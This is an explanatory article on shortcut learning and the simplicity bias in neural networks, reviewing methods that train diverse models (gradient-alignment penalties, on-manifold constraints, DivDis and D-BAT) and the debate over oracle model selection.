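# Evading the Simplicity Bias: training diverse models to avoid shortcut features

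## Why networks learn shortcuts, and why more of the same data does not help

A neural network trained to classify labelled examples often learns a rule that works on those examples for the wrong reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. One cause is the simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore more complex features that predict it equally well. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) proposed training many copies of a network together and penalising any two that respond to their inputs in the same way, so that some copies learn something other than the easiest rule.

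"Evading the Simplicity Bias" gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise birds in photographs. Suppose every bird in the training set appears against blue sky and nothing else does. Both the bird's shape and the background colour then predict the label. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average error on the training set. It usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples at a time and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This objective does not distinguish between the two features.

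A network that has learnt to detect only the sky will do well on new photographs that are in distribution, meaning they follow the same distribution as the training data. It will fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) photographs, such as a bird on a forest floor or a toy kite in the air. The blue background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. An ordinary held-out test does not expose the shortcut, because the test photographs are also in distribution. Teney and colleagues point out that a sky detector may even beat a shape detector in distribution, since the shapes of birds are often ambiguous.

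A training set that permits both detectors leaves the problem underspecified, meaning that several models fit the data equally well but behave differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish this from a second kind of failure, in which the shortcut is the better predictor during training. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the image does not show, in which case the most accurate classifier on data like the training set has to use it. The bird photographs could lead to either kind of failure, depending on how easy the shapes are to make out. The rest of this section mostly concerns the case where both features predict equally well.

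### What counts as simple

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy from that feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs a model puts in one class from those it puts in the other. Teney and colleagues later adopted this definition. If a feature is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, one cut at zero is enough. If the two classes instead alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four cuts, and the feature is more complex.

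Shah and colleagues built 50-dimensional inputs with one coordinate of the one-cut kind and 49 of the five-band kind, each able to predict the label perfectly by itself. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they scrambled some coordinates by replacing their values with ones unrelated to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple coordinate, but did not change when they scrambled all 49 complex ones. The networks had the capacity to learn the harder features, since they learnt the bands and reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was removed. In another version, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex coordinate gave 100%. The networks still used only the simple one and got about 95% on test data, so the bias lowered their accuracy even in distribution.

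The best-known result from that paper uses images that stack a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10, with zeros always paired with automobiles and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly using only the digit, though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help.

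All of these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues conjectured that the bias extends to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They restated the bias without hand-built features, as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and found this dependence in models trained on two photographic datasets.

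### The four-block collages

Teney and colleagues extended the two-part image to four parts. Each of their collages contains four greyscale tiles, 32 pixels square:

- a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST
- a 0 or 1 from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers
- a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST
- an automobile or a truck from CIFAR-10

Each collage has a label of 0 or 1. In all 51,200 training collages, the four tiles match the label, so a collage with label 1 always shows a handwritten 1, a house-number 1, a coat and a truck. The features are completely correlated, so no training example separates one from another. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, a single tile always matches the label, while the other three show either of their two classes at random.

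Scores on the four sets together show which tiles a model uses. A model that reads only the handwritten digit scores close to 100% on the MNIST set and 50%, the rate of guessing, on the other three. A model that used all four tiles, by taking an equal vote among four perfect single-tile classifiers and breaking ties at random, would score about 69% on every set. Both models would score close to 100% on an ordinary held-out set, where all the tiles agree.

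The collages imitate a vision task with no prior preference for any region of the image, so no tile is the correct one, and the aim is to find predictive patterns in all four. Teney and colleagues also trained their small network on collages with only one informative tile, to check that it could learn each one. It learned all four, with MNIST the easiest, followed by SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

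### Why more samples cannot settle the choice

It is tempting to think that a larger training set would sort this out. Under complete correlation it cannot, for reasons that have nothing to do with neural networks:

1. Suppose shape and sky agree on every photograph that a given source can produce. A perfect shape detector and a perfect sky detector then give the same answer on every photograph from that source.
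2. The two detectors therefore have the same error on any training set from the source, whether it holds a thousand photographs or a billion, and on any held-out set too.
3. Imagine two tasks, one to label birds and one to label blue skies. Both produce exactly the same training set. A learning procedure that receives only this set must treat the two tasks alike, so it will return the wrong detector for at least one of them.
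4. More independent samples give a more exact estimate of the source's distribution. But that distribution is itself compatible with both tasks, and knowing it perfectly would leave the choice open.
5. Something besides the samples must therefore make the choice. By default it is the algorithm's inductive bias, the set of assumptions by which it extends from training examples to new inputs. That bias has no necessary connection with what the designers wanted.

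Outside information might be, for example, a few labelled photographs of birds without sky or sky without birds, data from several environments where the correlation differs, or a person who inspects what the model responds to. Teney and colleagues make the same argument in causal terms. To work in new settings, a model has to use the features that determine the label, and the joint distribution of images and labels does not identify those features. They acknowledge that knowledge of a particular task sometimes narrows the possibilities enough to identify them, but that knowledge is also outside information.

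Real correlations are seldom complete, so a big enough collection will include some birds on the ground, and those photographs carry the missing information. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data a network needs to learn the intended rule. It models a trained network as a compressor that picks the rule with the shortest total description, which is the bits needed to write down the rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. Suppose the shortcut takes C₁ bits to write down and E₁ bits per example to encode the labels, and the intended rule takes C₂ and E₂. With N examples, the totals are C₁ + N·E₁ and C₂ + N·E₂. If the intended rule is more complex but predicts better, the compressor picks it once N exceeds (C₂ − C₁)/(E₁ − E₂).

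Rarer exceptions make the denominator smaller, so the switch requires more data. Under complete correlation, E₁ equals E₂ and the switch never happens. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks moved from feature to feature as predicted. In their account, more data can also do harm. Past a second threshold, the best compressor starts to use complex cues to the environment an image came from (watermarks, in their test), and these cues can fail in a new environment.

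### Why new random seeds give the same solution

Repeated training runs on the collages produce networks that rely on the same tile, even though the data leave the choice of tile open. Teney and colleagues trained 32 copies of a standard network from different random seeds, which set the initial weights, and repeated the experiment five times. Every copy relied on the MNIST digit and stayed at about chance on the other three test sets.

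A different random seed changes where training starts, but the simplicity bias still pushes every run towards the digit. Once the network labels every training example correctly from the digit alone, the loss is close to zero, so hardly any gradient remains for learning to use the coat or the truck.

D'Amour and colleagues varied only arbitrary choices, such as the seed, in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models performed similarly on data from the training distribution but differed widely on stress tests, which probe behaviour under changed conditions. The size of the gap between features likely explains why the collages give a different result. On the collages, one feature is much simpler than the others, and networks learn it every time. Natural data probably contain many cues of similar simplicity, so accidents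 of initialisation can determine which ones a network learns. If so, a new seed may lead to a different shortcut but still not to the intended feature. Shah and colleagues similarly attribute the benefits of ordinary ensembles to combining several simple, noisy features such as colour and texture.

### Where the bias comes from, and when it helps

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues attributed the bias to training with SGD rather than to neural networks themselves, because one can set a network's weights by hand so that it generalises arbitrarily badly. This explanation no longer holds as written, and later work by the same first author did much to revise it.

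*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and measured the complexity of the functions they computed, for instance by the amount of high-frequency variation. Complexity depended heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. With the common ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), virtually every random network computed a simple function, regardless of depth or weight size. Some weight settings do produce complex functions, as the hand-built example shows, but random draws almost never find them. With sine or tanh activations, complexity rose with depth and weight size. Two other standard components, residual connections and layer normalisation, also favoured simplicity.

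The architecture directly affects which shortcuts a network learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised the activation function on collages of MNIST and CIFAR tiles. A ReLU network used only the MNIST tile, but one optimised activation steered training towards CIFAR and another towards MNIST. They concluded that the bias is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Their method still relied on outside information, because they chose each activation using a validation set in which only the wanted tile was informative. With long enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on simple features. This fits a theoretical result in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) that the bias can become extreme as the training error approaches zero.

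So the training procedure still matters, as does the choice of optimiser. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), the Adam optimiser resists the bias more than plain gradient descent does. But the collage networks that read only the digit had trained with Adam, so its resistance has limits. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser. SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at once. They trained networks with each optimiser on digits with one added pixel whose position also revealed the label. SGD did better on the digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright, so neither optimiser is safer in general.

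The bias is also useful. In the 2025 experiments on ordinary image classification, optimised activations barely improved on ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, another widely used function. The larger gains came on tabular data, regression and arithmetic-like tasks, where a small change in the input can abruptly change the right answer. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, show a similar split. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned the nonlinear functions of small transformers to individual tasks. Models learnt addition two to three times faster, though few of the benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred better.

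*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger study of more than 6,000 small models. Tuned functions helped on all seven datasets. Those tuned on natural language were generally useful elsewhere, while those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard functions on language and code.

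## Penalising aligned input gradients: the method and its results

Networks trained from different random seeds still learn the same easy feature, so Teney and colleagues changed the training objective. They train several networks together, fitting each to the labelled examples and adding a penalty when the input gradients of any two networks align. Choosing one of the trained networks is a separate step.

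### The objective

The penalty compares input gradients. A model's input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of its output with respect to its input. When the input is an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. If a network uses only the handwritten digit in a collage, its gradient is zero everywhere outside the digit's tile.

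The dot product of two input gradients multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when both models respond to the same pixels in the same direction, zero when they respond to different pixels, and negative when they respond to the same pixels in opposite directions. For models f₁ to fₙ, training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Σₓ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x)

Here L(fᵢ) is the ordinary training loss of model i, (i, j) runs over all pairs of models, x runs over the training inputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient in the formula is that of the classifier's highest class score. Teney and colleagues also tried the gradient of the correct class's score and the gradient of the loss, and both did worse. They did not compare the networks' internal activations, because two networks that compute the same function could look different if their units were in a different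 order.

The penalty applies only at training points, but it is meant to make the models differ elsewhere. It can do this because, by a first-order Taylor expansion, a model's output near a training point x is f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d. Two models that fit the training data have almost the same output at x. If their gradients were also the same, they would approximately agree at nearby points, whereas different gradients make their outputs separate as the step d grows.

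Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) had already derived the dot product from this expansion in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*. They considered a small step, ε∇g(x), in the direction that raises a model g fastest. This step changes another model f by about ε∇f(x) · ∇g(x), so if the dot product is zero, f barely changes.

The approximation is only good close to the training data, and a photograph of a bird on a forest floor is far from one of a bird in the sky. Experiments are needed to show whether the models also diverge usefully at that distance. In addition, an input gradient describes a model's local behaviour exactly, but it can be a poor guide to the feature behind that behaviour. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that the largest gradient entries of normally trained image classifiers often don't fall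 on the parts of the image that matter for the task.

### An illustration with two features

In a made-up example, each input is a pair of numbers, the value of the shortcut followed by the value of the complex feature. The two are equal throughout training, with (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other. A model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of this score gives the class. The model's input gradient is its pair of weights, and any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data equally well.

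| Weights | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the shortcut, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the complex feature. The method is designed to produce pairs like this, whose weights have a dot product of zero and which give opposite answers at (1, −1), where the features disagree.

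But the weights (−1, 2) give an even lower penalty. They use the shortcut in reverse and compensate by doubling the weight on the complex feature. On the input (3, 1), where both features indicate the positive class, this model's score is −1, so its prediction is wrong. The raw dot product therefore rewards opposing gradients as well as independent ones. It also has no lower limit in this example. Weights of (−9, 10), for instance, still fit the data and bring it down to −9.

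Two models can have a dot product of exactly zero without separating the features. For example, the weights (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) fit the training data, have a dot product of zero and disagree at (1, −1), yet each model uses both features.

Models that use different features can still have aligned gradients. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) defines two features as orthogonal if they are statistically independent within each class and together determine the input. Suppose a and b are two such features, and the input consists of the numbers a and a − b. A model that uses a has the gradient (1, 0). A model that uses b has to subtract the second number from the first, so its gradient is (1, −1). The dot product of the gradients is 1, so the penalty pushes the two models apart even though they already use different features.

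Earlier methods differed in how they treated opposing gradients. Ross, Pan and colleagues penalised the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is smallest when they are perpendicular and penalises opposition as much as agreement. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, wanted the gradients to oppose each other, with an ideal cosine of −1 for two models. They were defending against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. An alteration that fools one network is least likely to fool another if their gradients point in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their penalty raised the accuracy of a five-network ensemble under a standard attack from 14.1% to 45.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.1% to 82.4%.

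Teney and colleagues found this earlier work only after they had started using input gradients. They tried cosines, a smooth version of the maximum over pairs and several more elaborate measures of alignment, but none beat the plain sum of dot products. Replacing the gradient entries with their absolute values worked about as well as keeping their signs. With absolute values the dot product cannot go below zero, so the penalty does not reward gradients for pointing in opposite directions, which suggests the results below do not depend on such a reward.

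### Training in parallel

Using input gradients to search for alternative rules goes back at least to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their procedure trains one model, marks the input entries it is most sensitive to, and trains the next model with a penalty on sensitivity to those entries. They tested it on five-by-five-pixel images that could be classified by either of two rules, which were whether the four corners share a colour and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. With ordinary training, the model learned the corner rule on every restart. With the procedure, the second model learned the other rule, and a third, penalised for using either, did no better than guessing. They intended a domain expert to inspect the models and choose among them.

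Teney and colleagues also began by training models one after another, but this failed on the collages. Each new model switched to another pixel of the same handwritten digit, and none moved to a different tile, even after a very large number of models. They had written the parallel version only as a baseline and were surprised when it did better. Their explanation is that a sequential penalty makes each model only marginally different from the one before, while penalising all pairs at once can produce several quite different models. The size of the images probably matters too. The corner rule uses only four pixels, so blocking them removes it, whereas a tile of 1,024 pixels nearly always contains another informative pixel.

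The underlying difficulty, which Ross, Pan and colleagues had described, is that two models can have perpendicular gradients in the space of all possible pixel values and still behave identically on realistic images, which occupy only a small part of that space. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a follow-up to "Evading the Simplicity Bias" by the same first author, addresses this with an on-manifold constraint, which the next section explains.

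For the collages, small networks work directly on the pixels. For photographs, Teney and colleagues passed each image through a pretrained ResNet, a widely used image network, and kept its weights frozen. They trained only small classifiers with two hidden layers on its output, and could fit 96 of them at once on a laptop's graphics processor. For these classifiers, the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the ResNet's features. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value worked clearly better than using the gradient alone. The product approximates the feature's contribution to the score for that image, so it is zero when the feature is absent, even if the classifier is sensitive to that feature.

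Because the ResNet averages its features over the whole image before passing them to the classifiers, the penalty can separate models by the kind of feature they use but not by where in the image they look. The classifiers also cannot use anything the ResNet does not extract. The authors saw no conceptual obstacle to training complete networks this way, but did not have the computing power to tune them.

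### From diversity to complexity

Teney and colleagues claim that making models different makes them learn more complex patterns. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Standard training returns the simplest rule that fits the training data.
2. The penalty makes the models in a set differ from one another, so at most one of them can be that rule.
3. Any other rule that fits the data is more complex than the simplest one.
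4. The remaining models have therefore learnt more complex rules than standard training would have found.

The first step is an empirical tendency, though it held for every seed on the collages. The second step can fail because the penalty compares gradients, not rules. Two models satisfy it if they read different pixels of the same digit, as happened in sequential training. The third step requires the simplest rule to be unique. If a dataset has many about equally simple cues, as natural photographs probably do, a model can change cues without becoming more complex. This step also requires an agreed measure of complexity, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broadly applicable one as still elusive.

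Even if the conclusion holds, it does not follow that any of the models is useful. At least one model has to learn the intended feature, and the complex rules that fit a training set far outnumber the intended ones. Some complex cues are themselves shortcuts, like the watermarks in the experiments of Marty and colleagues. Complexity is not always beneficial either. Zhang and colleagues built a training penalty that favours simpler functions, and it improved generalisation in image and text classification, in fine-tuning vision-language models and in reinforcement learning.

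Teney and colleagues argue that the harder a task is, the more likely it is that some accidental pattern in the data is simpler than the mechanism the designers want. If so, looking past the simplest rule improves the odds of finding that mechanism. When a reviewer asked whether each model might still mix shortcuts and robust features, they agreed that they could not guarantee any meaningful separation. They do claim that, in a large enough set, no model can be broken down into simpler, locally independent functions, and they cite earlier findings that perpendicular gradients lead to sparse models, which depend on few inputs. Sparsity seems to conflict with their argument that diversity brings complexity, but the two are compatible if "simple" can mean either depending on few inputs or being easy to learn. A classifier that uses only the car-or-truck tile depends on one part of the collage,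 but has a harder task than telling a 0 from a 1.

### What the experiments found

Almost all the published numbers are for whichever trained model scores best on the test data. This is called oracle selection, and it assumes a perfect way of choosing among the models. The baselines in the table below also use oracle selection. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

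| Test | Without penalty | With penalty | How the model was selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collages, average of four test sets | 62.7% | 78.5% | Best model on each test set |
| Biased Activity Recognition | 64.9% | 67.1% | Best model on the test set |
| PACS, average of four styles | 82.9% | 84.2% | Best model on the test style |
| VLCS, after training on PACS | 74.6% | 79.7% | Best model on PACS |

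The collages give the clearest evidence that the penalty changes what networks learn. The unpenalised figure is the best of 32 random seeds, all of which relied on the digit. Eight penalised networks reached 73.7%, and 96 reached 78.5%. More attempts cannot explain the improvement, since eight penalised networks beat 32 unpenalised ones. Networks trained on collages with a single informative tile average 83.9%, which serves as an upper bound, so the set of 96 closed about three quarters of the gap between the unpenalised figure and that bound. Accuracy dropped slightly between 8 and 16 models, which Teney and colleagues attribute to noise between runs.

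The 78.5% accuracy is an average that uses a different specialised network for each test set, so it depends on knowing which network to use. No single network achieves it. The four test sets require incompatible predictions on the same kind of collage, so even a perfect majority vote over the tiles, the best possible fixed rule, would average only about 69%.

Biased Activity Recognition is a set of photographs of people doing six activities. In training, each activity appears in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the setting changes in the test photographs. The gain of 2.2 points is modest, and the method is effectively tied with spectral decoupling, which trains one network with a penalty on large output scores and reached 67.0%. Teney and colleagues also chose the penalty weight λ using the OOD test set, so the test data influenced both how they trained the models and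 which one they reported.

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. The gain on PACS was 1.3 points. Teney and colleagues did most of their development on the collages and on PACS with art paintings as the test style. They chose art paintings because other methods' results suggested the clearest room for improvement there. The PACS average is therefore a somewhat favourable measure of how the method would do on a new problem.

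Comparing sets of models by their best member also favours sets whose accuracies vary more, because the best model in such a set will tend to score higher even when the average model is no better. This matters a good deal for small gains like those on PACS and Biased Activity Recognition.

The VLCS result is more persuasive on this point. VLCS combines photographs from four other collections, and Teney and colleagues used it to test models they had trained and selected on PACS. The selection used some OOD information, from the PACS test style, but no VLCS data, and the AUC on VLCS still rose by 5.1 points.

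### The dispute over selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already argued, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms under the same conditions. No algorithm beat standard training by more than one point on average over seven datasets, whichever selection rule they used. The choice of rule made a larger difference. On PACS, standard training scored 83.3% when they selected models by holding out one training style at a time, 85.7% with an ordinary validation set, and 87.1% with an oracle. The difference between the last two scores is about as large as the whole gain Teney and colleagues report on PACS.

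They allowed oracle results but asked researchers to label them as such and to limit access to the test domain. Their own limit was 20 queries per algorithm, which evaluating a set of 96 models would exceed. The same objection appears in *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, which includes oracle scores but states that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark.

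Teney and colleagues reply that their oracle figures are an upper bound meant to show what the set of models contains, and that selecting a model is a separate step that can use any kind of side information, such as a set of minimally altered examples with known answers. They add that three training styles carry too little information to identify the right model, so they are not surprised that no method beat standard training once Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz restricted access to the test domain.

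The reply is consistent with the argument that samples from one source cannot settle which feature is intended. In practice, someone with ten labelled photographs of birds away from the sky cannot train a good network on them, but can use them to rule out the sky detectors in an existing set of networks. However, the published accuracies only show how well the available networks perform, so this user cannot tell from them how accurate the network they end up with would be.

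Selecting a network by its accuracy on held-out training data requires no extra information, but it can lead to the wrong choice. On the collages, it would favour the networks that rely on the digit, because the digit is the easiest tile to classify correctly. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases from earlier research in which higher accuracy in distribution goes with lower accuracy out of distribution.

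A small amount of OOD data does not always solve the problem either. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), the test images combine familiar attributes in unfamiliar ways. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy gave results 9.26 points worse on average than selecting them with an oracle, and selecting by accuracy on one held-out combination of attributes gave results 9.97 points worse. The task differs, so the numbers may not carry over, but both losses are larger than any gain Teney and colleagues found on their photographic datasets.

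## Using unlabelled examples to make models differ: the on-manifold constraint, DivDis and D-BAT

Two models can satisfy the gradient penalty and still give the same answer on every realistic input. Suppose each input consists of three numbers, and the third is zero in all natural data. Linear models with weights (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have orthogonal gradients, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But whenever the third number is zero, both models output the first number.

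The part of pixel space that natural images occupy is called the data manifold. Collages shrunk to 16 pixels square have 256 pixels, but one estimate puts the dimension of their manifold at about 24. Most directions in pixel space are therefore like the third number in the example. Unlabelled images help because they show which variations occur, although they don't show which feature is the intended one.

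### Keeping gradients on the manifold

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad train several models in parallel and add two penalties to the usual classification loss. The first is c², where c is the cosine between two models' input gradients, as in earlier work by Ross, Pan and colleagues. When small random noise is added to an input, the correlation between the two models' outputs equals c. The mutual information between the outputs, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other, is −½ ln(1 − c²), which is zero exactly when the gradients are perpendicular.

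Most random noise points off the manifold, however, so the second penalty keeps each gradient close to it:

‖P(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²

Here P projects the gradient onto the manifold. In the three-number example, P sets the third entry to zero, so the gradient (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0) and the penalty is 1. If both models set their third weight to zero, this penalty disappears, but their gradients become identical, with a squared cosine of 1. To satisfy both constraints and still fit the labels, one model has to use predictive information in the second number.

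The projection is learned from unlabelled images, ideally like those expected at test time. The simpler version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The other uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them.

The table gives average accuracies on the four collage test sets, with oracle selection throughout.

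| Method | Number of models | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier dot-product penalty | 8 | 64.2% |
| Earlier dot-product penalty | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and on-manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and combination | 8 | 85.4% |
| Upper bound from training on test-domain data | – | 85.5% |

Fine-tuning switches both penalties off and assigns each pixel of a training image to the model whose gradient is largest at that pixel. The other models receive a random value in its place, which keeps the models distinct as they become more accurate. The combination step trains a new model on the pixels assigned to several of the best models.

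The on-manifold penalty mainly reduces the number of models needed. Without it, each model relied on one or a few pixels, but with it the gradients covered whole regions of the image. On its own, it did not match 128 models trained with the earlier penalty. Most of the remaining gain came from fine-tuning, and the comparison does not include a fine-tuned version of the earlier method. The autoencoder had also learned from the unlabelled test collages, which contain every combination of tiles. The earlier penalty's 64.2% is lower than the 73.7% that Teney and colleagues first reported for eight models, perhaps because the follow-up prepared the images differently.

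Accuracy fell with more than 24 models, which fits the theory, since a 24-dimensional space has room for only 24 mutually perpendicular directions.

The method also helped on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images to classify as tumour or normal, where the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Twelve linear classifiers used the features of a frozen pretrained network. Accuracy at the test hospital was 68.4% with standard training and 82.5% for the best model from the full method. These figures are for one of ten pretrained networks, and the gains across the ten ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points.

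These results again assume an oracle, and the best models for the validation hospital were typically not the best for the test hospital. A small labelled sample could probably replace the oracle, because accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

The classifiers can share a feature extractor only if it is frozen. *Predicting is not Understanding* explains that a trainable extractor could put the same feature on several output channels. For example, if it outputs the sky's colour twice, one classifier can use the first copy, with gradient (1, 0), and another the second, with gradient (0, 1). Their gradients are perpendicular even though both classifiers use the sky's colour.

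### DivDis: independent predictions

Comparing predictions on real images avoids both problems. A weight on a direction that never varies cannot change such a prediction, and neither can a second copy of the same feature. This approach is called output disagreement. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a version called DivDis, which works as follows:

1. Build one network with a shared body and several heads, each a separate final layer that makes its own predictions.
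2. Train every head to fit the labelled training data.
3. At the same time, run the network on unlabelled images from the target distribution, meaning the conditions of use, and minimise the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads.
4. Optionally, keep the proportion of each class that a head predicts close to a chosen value, such as its proportion in the training labels. Without this term, a head could give every target image the same label, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything.
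5. Rank the target images by how much the heads disagree, obtain labels for the few most disputed ones, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

In the bird example, the unlabelled photographs would include birds on the ground and kites in the sky. If one head detects sky and the other detects shape, their predictions differ on these photographs, and a single label can show which head to keep. One label was enough on images pairing an MNIST digit with a CIFAR vehicle, though most of the experiments used 16. A person can also choose a head without any target labels, by checking which part of a training image each head responds to.

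### D-BAT: outright disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It trains separate networks one after another. The first gets standard training. The second fits the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to class 1, the penalty for one image is

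−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each samples its answer from its own predicted probabilities. When both are 90% confident, the penalty is about 1.71 if they predict the same class and 0.20 if they predict opposite classes.

Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst-case argument. The correct labels for the new images are unknown, but some model that fits the training data presumably gets them right. They therefore train the second model to fit the training data while differing from the first as much as possible. They analyse a simple case in which two binary features always match in training and always conflict in the unlabelled data, and prove that the second model learns the feature the first did not.

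Training the models in sequence works for D-BAT, although it failed for Teney and colleagues on the collages. It probably works because a model that only switches to another pixel of the same digit makes the same predictions, so the switch does not lower D-BAT's penalty. Sequential training also preserves the simplest model, which is useful because the simplest feature may be the intended one.

On the paired digit and vehicle images, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other classes instead of cars and trucks. On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different hospital.

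A poor choice of unlabelled data can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can keep using the first model's feature and reverse its answers only on images that look unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method then fails to produce diverse features.

### Independence and disagreement compared

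The two measures differ most when models give opposite answers. For two heads, mutual information is the sum, over all pairs of answers a and b, of p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]. The table assumes each head gives definite answers and picks each class half the time.

| Relation between the heads | Both answer 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Both answer 1 | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
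| Always agree | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Agree on half the examples | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Always give opposite answers | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

DivDis favours heads that agree on half the examples, while D-BAT favours models that disagree on every example. Lee and colleagues defend independence by arguing that a model and its exact reverse disagree everywhere but use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure because it assigns no diversity to two models that always disagree.

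The DivDis and D-BAT papers illustrated their cases with similar two-dimensional tasks but different unlabelled data. The DivDis data included points where the two candidate rules agree as well as points where they conflict, while the D-BAT data contained only points where they conflict.

### How the unlabelled data decide which method works

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces the dispute to this difference. It defines the spurious ratio, r, as the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the correct answer. The ratio is 1 under complete correlation, 0.5 when the shortcut is no better than guessing between two classes, and 0 when the shortcut is always wrong.

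Suppose the first model has learned the shortcut, and the intended model agrees with it on a share r of the unlabelled examples. DivDis looks for a second model that agrees with the first on half of these examples, so it suits r = 0.5. D-BAT looks for one that never agrees with the first, so it suits r = 0. Benoit and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on the two-dimensional task, using a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence. At r = 0, that version found a diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules. At r = 0.5, D-BAT found the exact reverse of the shortcut, which gets even the training examples wrong.

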